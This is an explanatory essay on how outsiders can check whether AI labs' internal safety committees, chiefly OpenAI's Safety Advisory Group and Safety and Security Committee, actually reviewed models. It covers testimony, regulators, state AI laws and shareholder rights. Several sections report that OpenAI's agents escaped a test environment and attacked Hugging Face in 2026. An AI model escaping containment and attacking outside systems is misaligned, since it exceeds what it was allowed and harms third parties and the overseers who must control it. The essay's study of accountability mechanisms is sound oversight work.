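# How outsiders can verify that an AI lab's internal safety committee met and deliberated as its published framework states

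## What the committees are and what their frameworks promise

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from those models and who inside the company decides. A framework usually lists dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, sets a threshold at which each capability becomes a serious concern, and describes the safeguards the company will have in place before it trains or releases a model beyond that threshold. Many frameworks also assign review of the evidence to a safety committee, which here means any internal body of directors or staff that reviews or decides safety questions under the framework. The committee works in private, so a reviewer, meaning any outsider who wants to check that it did its work, has to start with what the company has promised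 in the published text.

Labs name a body because test results alone seldom settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that finding rests partly on "holistic judgment", and it helps if the people making it are not only the team waiting to launch the product. In a progress report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the purpose of its staff committee was "structured oversight and decision making". A sample framework from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has separate headings for defining responsibilities, allocating resources and keeping records.

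### OpenAI's two committees

OpenAI has a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Most of the public evidence about safety committees concerns these two.

| | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Senior OpenAI staff from several functions; names not in the framework | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation |
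| Chair | A rotating post; OpenAI Leadership appoints | Zico Kolter |
| Main task | Assess capabilities and safeguards for each covered deployment | Oversee safety and security practices across OpenAI |
| Power | Recommends | Can require mitigations, including a halt to a release |
| Answers to | OpenAI Leadership | The Foundation's board |
| Framework rules on meetings, minutes or votes | None | None |

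Before a covered deployment, staff run automated evaluations and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG reads it and concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed one, or needs deeper testing. For a model over the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, in which they match each route to severe harm with a safeguard and estimate the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose others. Its recommendation goes to OpenAI Leadership, which makes the final decision. The framework defines Leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates.

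Covered deployments include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally and some systems used only internally, such as agents that substantially advance the capability frontier. The SAG itself decides whether unclear cases are covered.

The SAG is an advisory body. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, can reject its recommendations and can act without it. OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the group doesn't have to vote. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the SAG, along with the group's decision and reasoning. It could still truthfully tell a reviewer that there are no minutes without having broken its framework.

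The SSC has changed more. When the board created it in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, three other directors and five of the company's technical and policy experts, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Four months later the company made it an independent oversight committee under Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists the other members as Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, and no longer includes Altman. Company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

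OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) that builds the models. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for commitments. According to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general investigated for about a year and a half and secured concessions to ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, gives a more detailed account of the terms.

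By that account, the SSC is now a committee of the Foundation's board. It oversees the corporation's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions in that area, and can require mitigations up to and including halting a release. Its chair sits only on the Foundation's board but may observe the corporation's board meetings. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The corporation must also supply the Foundation with staff and resources at no cost.

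This is considerably more than the SSC has under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which predates the agreements. Under that framework, the SSC has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, but the board holds the power to reverse decisions. The agreements presumably take precedence, but it is hard to judge from outside how far they reach in practice. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right or the board resolution that details the committee's authority, and has not explained how it interprets "safety and security". These details matter for verification because a major release without the SSC's prior approval is a breach if approval is mandatory, but may be fully compliant if the SSC merely has the option to step in.

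The agreements also required that, within a year, at least one director besides Kolter sit only on the Foundation's board. At the time, all the other directors sat on both boards, so the people overseeing the corporation were mostly the people running it. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC, and would be only a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. His appointment appears to meet the requirement. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. The announcement names Kolter as chair but does not list the SSC's other members, so the 2024 list may be out of date.

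OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, after its agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", its highest capability level. But in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, it placed its Astra model at that level for cybersecurity, still under the existing framework. The April 2025 text appears to be the latest published version, although OpenAI added a separate document in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union.

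OpenAI's more recent wording is looser. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a blog post from November 2026, says the company's determinations at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. The April 2025 framework makes the SAG responsible for reviewing each covered deployment. The post does not amend the framework, and OpenAI may not have meant anything by the different wording, but a reviewer should still ask which document describes current practice.

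### Officers and councils at other labs

Other large developers rely less on a single named committee. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who were to share them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of early 2025 listed several internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, as examples of bodies that would approve a response plan once a model reached an alert threshold. Microsoft left the final decision to executive officers or their delegates. Meta referred to senior decision-makers without naming a standing committee, and xAI said it intended to designate "risk owners" for particular risks.

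None of these 2025 texts appears to set a meeting schedule, require minutes or prescribe a vote. Labs revise their frameworks often, and Anthropic has since rewritten its own, so these texts may not reflect current rules. A reviewer needs the version in force on the date of the decision under review. If that version leaves the decision to one or two officers, there may be no committee meeting to verify, and the reviewer would look for a dated determination with reasons instead.

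### Four claims that need different evidence

A lab that says publicly that its safety committee reviewed a model may be claiming as many as four things: that the committee exists, that it met, that it deliberated, and that the company followed its decision. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

Outsiders can establish that a committee exists mostly from documents and names, such as a resolution creating it and a list of its members. Some of this is public for the SSC. OpenAI publishes a description of the SAG's role, but the framework doesn't name any of its members, so outsiders largely rely on the company's word. The arrangements behind a name can also change while the name stays in use. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required a Preparedness team to send the SAG regular reports. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company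 had disbanded that team, which OpenAI denied, according to an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The dispute is over whether a Preparedness team remains; nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. Reviewers can usefully ask who prepared the reports for a given model, whatever the team was called.

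OpenAI's framework promises that the SAG will review, assess and recommend, but not that it will meet. Members could do all of this by commenting on a shared document. Unless the company has claimed elsewhere that a meeting took place, the fair test is whether the SAG's members reviewed the reports before Leadership decided. To show that a committee met, a reviewer needs evidence tied to particular people and times, such as invitations, attendance lists and call logs.

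To verify deliberation, a reviewer has to learn what papers the members had, how long they had them, what they asked and whether anything changed as a result. A recorded approval shows none of this. Some of the best public evidence about the SSC is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit over OpenAI's structure. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay of models twice, and had many other times asked for information or data before its final review, which also caused delay. A committee that holds up releases to get more data is doing more than approving them. However, the public details do not include when or why the committee used these powers, and Kolter was describing his own committee. His testimony supports the claim that the SSC has deliberated at times, but does not establish that it deliberated over any particular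 model.

To check whether the company followed the committee's decision, a reviewer compares the decision record (the minutes, memo or approval message that states what the committee decided and why) with when the company released the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. What counts as a failure depends on the committee's powers. Leadership may reject the SAG's advice, so a release against that advice would not breach the framework. Arguably, neither would a release with no SAG review, because OpenAI reserves Leadership's right to decide without the group. But if the SSC required a mitigation and the corporation ignored it, the corporation would be breaking a commitment to two attorneys general.

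### Compliance, adequacy and who holds the records

All four claims belong to a compliance review, which checks whether a lab does what its framework says. An adequacy review checks whether following the framework would be good enough. The same fact can matter to both. Not For Private Gain points out that the SSC consists of part-time directors and that no public evidence shows dedicated staff supporting its oversight. An adequacy review would consider whether part-time directors can oversee a company of this kind. A compliance review would check whether the corporation has supplied the staff that the agreements require, which the lack of public evidence does not settle.

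Reviewers should report whether a lab kept its promises separately from how strong those promises were, because a lab can do well on one and badly on the other. A lab that promises only that a committee "may" review its decisions will easily pass a compliance review, while one that promises a written decision before every training run will sometimes fail but may still be the more careful lab.

The two reviews also need different materials. An adequacy reviewer can do much of the work from the published text and a knowledge of the risks. A compliance reviewer needs to know what happened inside the company, which holds nearly all the records. OpenAI commits to documenting the SAG's reasoning, but nothing in its framework entitles an outsider to see the decision record. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information.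 The public receives an account of the testing and of the reasons for deployment, which OpenAI may redact or summarise. Verification is difficult mainly because the company under review chooses what to write down, keep and show. An outsider who sees no record of a review cannot tell whether the review never happened, nobody wrote it down, or the company has a record it hasn't released.

Legal authority does not immediately remove the difficulty. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company failed to comply with its own internal policies and that it answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI replied that it had engaged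 constructively with the attorney general's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the state's description is even roughly right, an office with subpoena power and a standing agreement with the company still lacked the internal records it wanted four months after the attack.

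## Obtaining evidence through courts, regulators and shareholders

A lab has no general duty to open its committee's files to the public. If it won't volunteer them, only parties to a lawsuit, government agencies and, within limits, shareholders can demand them. Everyone else, including most reviewers, depends on what these people make public, such as a trial transcript or an exhibit to a court filing. California's complaint suggests that even a subpoena may produce little at first.

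### Lawsuits and Kolter's testimony

In a US federal civil case, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath before trial, a process called discovery. To reach discovery, a plaintiff needs standing, which roughly means a personal injury that the court can remedy, and a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss. Discovery covers anything relevant to a claim or defence, as long as the burden is proportionate and the material isn't subject to privilege, the legal right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers. It can include committee minutes, members' papers, calendar entries and chat messages. A party can also list topics, such as the dates of a committee's meetings and who attended, and the company must supply a witness prepared to testify about them.

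Doubting a lab's account of its committee would not by itself give a member of the public standing to sue. Elon Musk got to trial because he had co-founded and funded OpenAI, and claimed that its leaders had breached a charitable trust. He sued in 2024, and a jury heard the evidence in spring 2026. The subject of the case limited what the lawyers could explore. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told them, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The safety committee came up because it was relevant to whether OpenAI had kept to its charitable mission.

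Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Six months earlier, in an Associated Press interview that Fortune (2025) published, he had talked about the range of issues his four-person panel considers. In court, he specified the number of delay requests under oath, and opposing lawyers could cross-examine him.

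A reviewer can fairly conclude from this that the SSC sees information about at least some models before release, conducts what its chair calls a final review, and asked for a delay twice between its creation in May 2024 and May 2026. This is good evidence that the committee is active.

Besides the dates and reasons, the quoted testimony omits which models the requests concerned, how long the delays lasted, whether the members met to discuss them, and whether anyone disagreed. "Requested" is also weaker than "required". The SSC has the power to require a delay, and outsiders cannot distinguish a request that management chose to grant from an order it had to obey. The absence of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays management would readily accept. Kolter testified two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face,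 so his testimony does not show what the committee knew about the attack.

The phrase "sort of formally" leaves unclear whether the two requests were put in writing. If they were formal, each should be recorded in a resolution, a letter or at least an email. A reviewer who gets any access to the SSC's files should ask for those records early, because they would probably show which model was involved, the date and the reasons. If Kolter made the requests by phone, there may be no record, which would also be useful to know.

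Outsiders can read trial testimony and most of the exhibits shown to the jury. They generally can't see the many more documents the parties exchange in discovery, because courts routinely issue protective orders to keep these confidential. A journalist or advocacy group can ask the judge to unseal a particular filing, which is much cheaper than bringing a case. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the jury found for OpenAI and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict decided Musk's legal claims but did not establish whether any given safety review took place.

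### The dispute over the Deployment Safety Board

The trial also revived a dispute about an older body, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), through which OpenAI and Microsoft jointly approved models before release. The dispute is a rare public example of someone checking a claimed approval against the records and reporting a mismatch.

According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, OpenAI's directors were considering three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4 in the winter of 2022, and Altman told them that the DSB had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the DSB had approved only one. Hagey also writes that, around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval. The independent directors found out only when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them on the way out of a board meeting.

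Toner's check required no technical expertise. She had a claim that each of three items had been approved, and she asked to see the approvals. She could insist because she was a director, and directors of a Delaware corporation have a much broader right to see its records than outsiders do.

A later allegation concerns a model that may have skipped the DSB. In recorded testimony played in court on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. In Hagey's earlier account of the episode, Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such clearance.

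Murati is a first-hand witness to what Altman told her. The lawyers' own messages or testimony would be better evidence of what they had or hadn't decided, but OpenAI might claim privilege over both. Murati now runs a competing AI company, which gives her a possible motive. But her account is harder to dismiss as a grudge because she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the board to justify removing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

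Other testimony on the subject is weaker than a news summary may suggest. Musk's side was paying David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour as an expert on governance. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told him that the model was GPT-4 Turbo and that Altman had released it without a safety review. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe. But according to Piedmont Exedra, he was answering on the assumption that Molo would prove those facts. His answer is an opinion about how boards should behave, so a reviewer should not count him as a second witness to the missing review.

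Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified more generally: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Khaleej Times reports that Shivon Zilis, who was also on the board, said the directors had voiced "extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Her account is evidence that management left the board out, but it doesn't show that the DSB failed to review ChatGPT. Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she isn't a neutral witness either.

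Altman offered the jury little rebuttal when Molo pressed him on the former directors' accusations of dishonesty. He mostly asked to be directed to specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. When Molo said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. These replies do not address what the DSB approved.

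OpenAI had given a fuller answer in March 2024, when it published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm concluded that the earlier board had not removed Altman out of concern about product safety or security. That finding is about the directors' motives, so it could be correct even if the DSB had approved only one enhancement out of three.

The DSB's approval records would probably settle both allegations, but neither company appears to have published them. Because the DSB was a joint body, Microsoft should have copies of at least some of its papers, and as a co-defendant in Musk's case it was also subject to discovery. Wherever a committee includes, or reports to, people from another organisation, reviewers should seek the committee's records from that organisation too, since the lab does not control the only copy.

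### Requests from Congress

Any member of Congress can write to a lab and ask about its safety committee without first having to justify the request. The lab doesn't have to answer. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but usually only when its chair or a majority of its members supports one.

Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked the most pointed public questions about the SSC in a letter of this kind to Altman on 9 September 2026. He asked when the committee had learned of the breaches by OpenAI's agents, and what part it had played in overseeing the investigation and the work with independent auditors. He also asked for any recommendations the company had rejected or not implemented. He wanted answers by 24 September, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

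Blumenthal described the SSC as making recommendations, which was its original role, but since the restructuring it also has a right of approval. OpenAI could therefore truthfully tell him that nobody had rejected a recommendation, without mentioning any approval the committee had withheld. It would be safer to ask for every recommendation, requirement, approval and refusal since a given date, with the decision record for each.

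OpenAI replied to the House members who wrote to it in August. In a follow-up letter, Representative Greg Casar listed the material OpenAI had pointed them to, all of it already public: a conference presentation, a company blog post, technical reports, and assessments by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that had examined the incident. California describes the response to its subpoenas in similar terms, although the subpoenas, unlike the House members' letter, had legal force.

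James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, has requested all documents and communications related to a different internal body, OpenAI's audit committee. The board set up that committee to investigate possible conflicts of interest among Altman and other officers and never disclosed its findings, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reports. As a committee chair, Comer is better placed than Blumenthal or Casar to issue a subpoena if the request is refused. Members of Congress like to publish such letters, so the public usually sees them, but it sees the answers only if someone releases them.

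### Attorneys general, the FTC and the European Commission

The restructuring agreements give the attorneys general of California and Delaware unusual access to OpenAI. The leaders of the OpenAI Foundation and of the corporation it controls must meet regularly with the attorney general's office. Not For Private Gain notes that another provision entitles the attorney general to retain experts at the nonprofit's expense. Neither power depends on a suspected violation. An attorney general could, for instance, hire someone with board oversight experience to review a year of SSC papers and report on what the committee had considered.

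It is not known whether anyone has done so. The offices have published nothing about how often the meetings take place or what they cover, so the public has little way to tell whether the state is checking on the committee. Not For Private Gain lists this commitment as "presumed compliant". The summary of the agreements also mentions no specific right to the SSC's minutes, so the attorneys general may have to ask for them or use their ordinary investigative powers.

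The agreements provide for one public document, a report that the corporation must publish at least once a year on its progress toward its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover how and when the SSC has used its authority, how the company told the committee about safety incidents, and what staff and money the committee has. These are sensible requests, but the report only has to demonstrate progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could comply without disclosing when the committee met.

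California's attorney general can also use ordinary investigative powers, and the office opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face incident before it sued OpenAI in November 2026. The lawsuit lets the state demand documents through discovery, and a judge can now rule on any that OpenAI withholds. Records that either side attaches to a filing become public unless the judge seals them. The rest of the investigative file will probably stay closed because California's public records law largely exempts such files.

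The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can issue a civil investigative demand. Much like a subpoena, it can require documents, written answers and testimony. The FTC needs reason to believe that the recipient has material relevant to a possible violation, such as an unfair or deceptive business practice, but it doesn't need a judge's permission. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

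The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026 about their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. Those demands could well cover a safety committee's papers about an incident. The FTC would be interested in whether a company had misled consumers, for example by advertising a safety review that it never carried out. An internal lapse that no public statement concealed would be harder to treat as deception, though the FTC could still ask whether it was an unfair practice.

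Very little of the evidence the FTC demands from a company becomes public while the investigation is running. Federal law restricts the agency from disclosing this material and exempts it from freedom of information requests. A company that challenges a demand normally does so in a public petition, which can reveal what the agency asked for. Otherwise, outsiders have to wait for a complaint or a settlement.

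The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask companies that provide general-purpose AI models for the technical documentation the Act requires and any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline, but it doesn't have to show that the company has probably done something wrong. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they fail to comply or supply misleading information.

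These requests could cover a safety committee through the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign to show how they meet the Act's requirements. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to defining who oversees severe risks at each level of the organisation, and the code gives a board committee as an example. The Commission could reasonably ask such a company to explain how its committee oversees those risks in practice and to provide records showing this. The Act requires officials to protect confidential business information, so the public would probably learn of a request only if the Commission took action or the company mentioned it.

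### What the AI statutes let outsiders check

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure they carry it out. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments.

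Anyone can check online whether these documents exist and are consistent with each other. Not For Private Gain mentions claims that OpenAI violated California's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which shows that outsiders are already making such comparisons. SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish minutes, attendance or votes. Companies also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the public doesn't receive the summaries.

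The most useful part of SB 53 for checking claims about a safety committee is its ban on materially false or misleading statements by a large developer about its implementation of, or compliance with, its own framework. If a lab's framework requires committee review, and the lab writes in a release report that the committee reviewed the model's safeguards when no review took place, the lab has probably broken the law, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue, but a reviewer can still collect a lab's specific statements about its committee, with dates, and send any contradictions to the attorney general's office.

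A lab has some control over how much this rule covers, because it writes the framework. For example, Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's legal compliance document of May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, omits the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG's) responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards, a central feature of the older Preparedness Framework. The newer document also applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally. If that document is the framework that counts under SB 53, OpenAI could release a model without SAG review, contrary to the Preparedness Framework, and arguably not violate the duty to follow its framework.

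Falsely claiming that the SAG had reviewed the model would be riskier. SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document the statement refers to. I expect a claim of committee review to be covered, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The company can't retaliate against them for telling the attorney general that it has violated the statute, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These protections would often cover someone who prepares reports for a safety committee, and that person would know whether the committee had received them. At many labs, such an employee may be the most likely source of the first solid evidence that a review never happened.

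New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows SB 53 closely. Large developers must then publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee these companies and issue annual reports. The attorney general can seek penalties for false statements, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act mainly helps reviewers by giving a second state authority the power to act on false claims of compliance, and by creating an office whose reports might describe how labs' governance works in practice.

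Unlike SB 53, Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. OpenAI called for independent audits in a letter to California's governor after the Hugging Face attack, though *OpenAI Report Card* objects that the company's own reforms remain voluntary. An auditor can find out whether the committee reviewed each model by comparing the lab's decision records with its releases, but will learn much less from only reading the framework and interviewing a compliance officer. How much weight an audit's conclusion deserves therefore depends on what the auditor tested and which period the audit covered.

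California's auditor registry can help outsiders identify who carried out an audit. Registration doesn't give an auditor the right to enter a lab or see its files, and it isn't evidence that a particular committee met.

### Shareholders' rights and securities disclosure

Many AI companies, including OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic, are Delaware corporations. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a stockholder inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, meaning one related to their interest as a stockholder. Investigating possible mismanagement would qualify, but curiosity about AI safety wouldn't. A stockholder investigating mismanagement needs a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing, which is a low standard of proof. A documented safety failure, together with signs that directors had ignored warnings, might meet it.

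Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect corporate records in March 2025. Before then, stockholders could sometimes obtain large amounts of internal correspondence. Boeing, for example, handed over more than 600,000 pages after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed. The amended law defines "books and records" as a list of mostly formal documents, which still includes the minutes of the board and its committees, records of any action they took, and the materials they received in connection with those actions. A stockholder must describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose.

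A court can order more in two situations. If the company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce their functional equivalent. It can also order other specific records if the stockholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary and essential. Stockholders will now usually need one of these exceptions to get emails and chat messages, which often show what people really thought.

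For OpenAI, the main obstacle is that neither committee belongs to the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the corporation in which investors hold stock. A stockholder can demand the minutes of that board, but the SSC is a committee of the board of the corporation's parent, the Foundation, a nonprofit in which investors hold no shares. The SAG is a staff committee, so its records aren't on the list of those a stockholder can demand either, unless its reports went to the corporation's board in connection with a decision. The corporation's minutes could still help, because Kolter has the right to observe the corporation's board meetings, and the minutes might record when he attended and whether he reported an SSC decision.

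Section 220 works better when a safety decision goes to the corporation's own board. Under Anthropic's 2025 policies, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer had to share their main decisions with the board. If they did so at a meeting, the minutes and board papers should show it. Private companies often ask stockholders to waive inspection rights, so investors and employees who hold shares should check their agreements first.

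The company can require a stockholder to keep the records confidential, so the public usually sees them only if a lawsuit follows. For example, after Blue Bell's ice cream caused a fatal listeria outbreak, a stockholder obtained the company's board minutes under Section 220, and they became central to a lawsuit about whether the directors had overseen food safety at all.

Companies with shares listed in the United States must also disclose in their annual proxy statements how many times the board and its audit, nominating and compensation committees met in the past year. They must name any director who attended fewer than 75% of the meetings of the board and the committees they served on. No rule requires a meeting count for safety committees, so a listed AI company would not have to disclose that its safety committee had never met. It would have to describe the board's role in overseeing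 risk and, in its annual report, identify any board committee responsible for overseeing cybersecurity risks.

Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. The corporation would then have to tell investors about material risks, and one of those might be that the SSC, a committee of the nonprofit Foundation, can halt its products. Securities and Exchange Commission officials comment on draft offering documents, and the agency later publishes those comments with the company's replies. Investors could also bring claims over a false statement about the SSC if it was important enough to affect their decisions. A listing would not by itself make the SSC's meetings public, because the corporation would be selling the shares and the SSC belongs to the Foundation.

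### The routes compared

The table sets out what each route offers someone checking a claim about a safety committee.

| Route | Who may use it | What they must show first | Committee records within reach | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil lawsuit | A person or organisation with standing | A viable claim, and the records' relevance to it | Minutes, papers, messages and testimony, unless privileged | Testimony, exhibits and filings, unless sealed |
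| Congressional request | Any member by letter; committees by subpoena | Nothing for a letter; committee authority for a subpoena | Whatever the lab volunteers, or the subpoena covers | The letter, and sometimes the reply |
| OpenAI restructuring agreements | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Nothing | Whatever OpenAI provides at meetings or to experts | An annual report on the mission; nothing about the meetings |
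| State investigation | State attorney general | Legal authority over the subject | Potentially all relevant, unprivileged records | Mostly court filings, if the state sues |
| FTC demand | FTC | Reason to believe the lab holds relevant material | Relevant documents, written answers and testimony | A complaint, a settlement or the lab's challenge |
| EU AI Act request | European Commission | A stated purpose and a need for the information | Required documentation and other compliance records | Little, unless the Commission acts |
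| SB 53 | Anyone can read the disclosures; California's attorney general enforces | Nothing to read them; a violation to obtain penalties | None directly | The framework and release reports, with redactions |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Anyone can read the disclosures; New York authorities oversee and enforce | Nothing to read them; a violation to obtain penalties | None directly | Safety protocols and the state office's annual reports |
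| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Auditors | Nothing; the audit is annual | Depends on the scope of the audit | Depends on what the lab or state publishes |
| California auditor registry | People checking an auditor's status | Nothing | None | Information about auditors, not committees |
| Delaware Section 220 | Stockholders of the corporation | A proper purpose, and a credible basis for any suspected wrongdoing | Minutes and papers of the corporation's board and its committees | Usually nothing, unless a lawsuit follows |
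| US securities disclosure | Anyone, once the company is listed | Nothing | Meeting counts for audit, nominating and compensation committees | All of the required disclosures |

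## Negotiating access with the lab

A reviewer with no legal power to demand a lab's records has to agree with the lab on who will carry out the review, who will pay for it, what it will cover, which records and people the reviewer can see, whether the reviewer can attend meetings, and who controls publication. The lab has more bargaining power because it can end the talks. The agreements of autumn 2026 suggest that labs will give outsiders access to their models more readily than to their decision-making.

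Most of those agreements concern embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a lab with access to staff and internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to them on 12 September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary and one page long, and Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could arguably keep this pledge by having someone test a model's safeguards, without giving any outsider access to its safety committee.

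### Choosing a reviewer

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists possible reviewers: the Big Four accounting firms, organisations that evaluate AI models, consultancies, AI auditors, security auditors, law firms and mixed teams. It suggests using a Big Four firm alone for the most basic review and adding an evaluation organisation or other experts for more ambitious ones. This pairing makes sense because few organisations have both audit skill and AI expertise.

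Accountants routinely test whether a control worked throughout a period by tracing a sample of transactions to their approvals and checking the dates. They could check in much the same way whether the SAG reviewed each model before Leadership decided. But they would struggle to tell whether a Capabilities Report left out an alarming result, or whether an internal agent was advanced enough to need a review.

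An evaluation organisation can judge those things, but it may have little experience of auditing an organisation's procedures. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, had no right or responsibility to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked enough access for a proper evaluation. METR has much better access now, but its published work is still mainly about models and risks.

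Lawyers are good at reading minutes and questioning witnesses, but a law firm normally owes its duties to its client, which can often keep the full report confidential. OpenAI, for example, published only a summary of WilmerHale's review of Altman's removal. Readers of such a summary have to trust the company's choice of what to include.

The expertise the team needs depends on the claim it is checking. An accountant or lawyer with good access could probably establish that a committee met. To judge whether the committee deliberated, the team also needs someone who understands the evidence well enough to have served on it.

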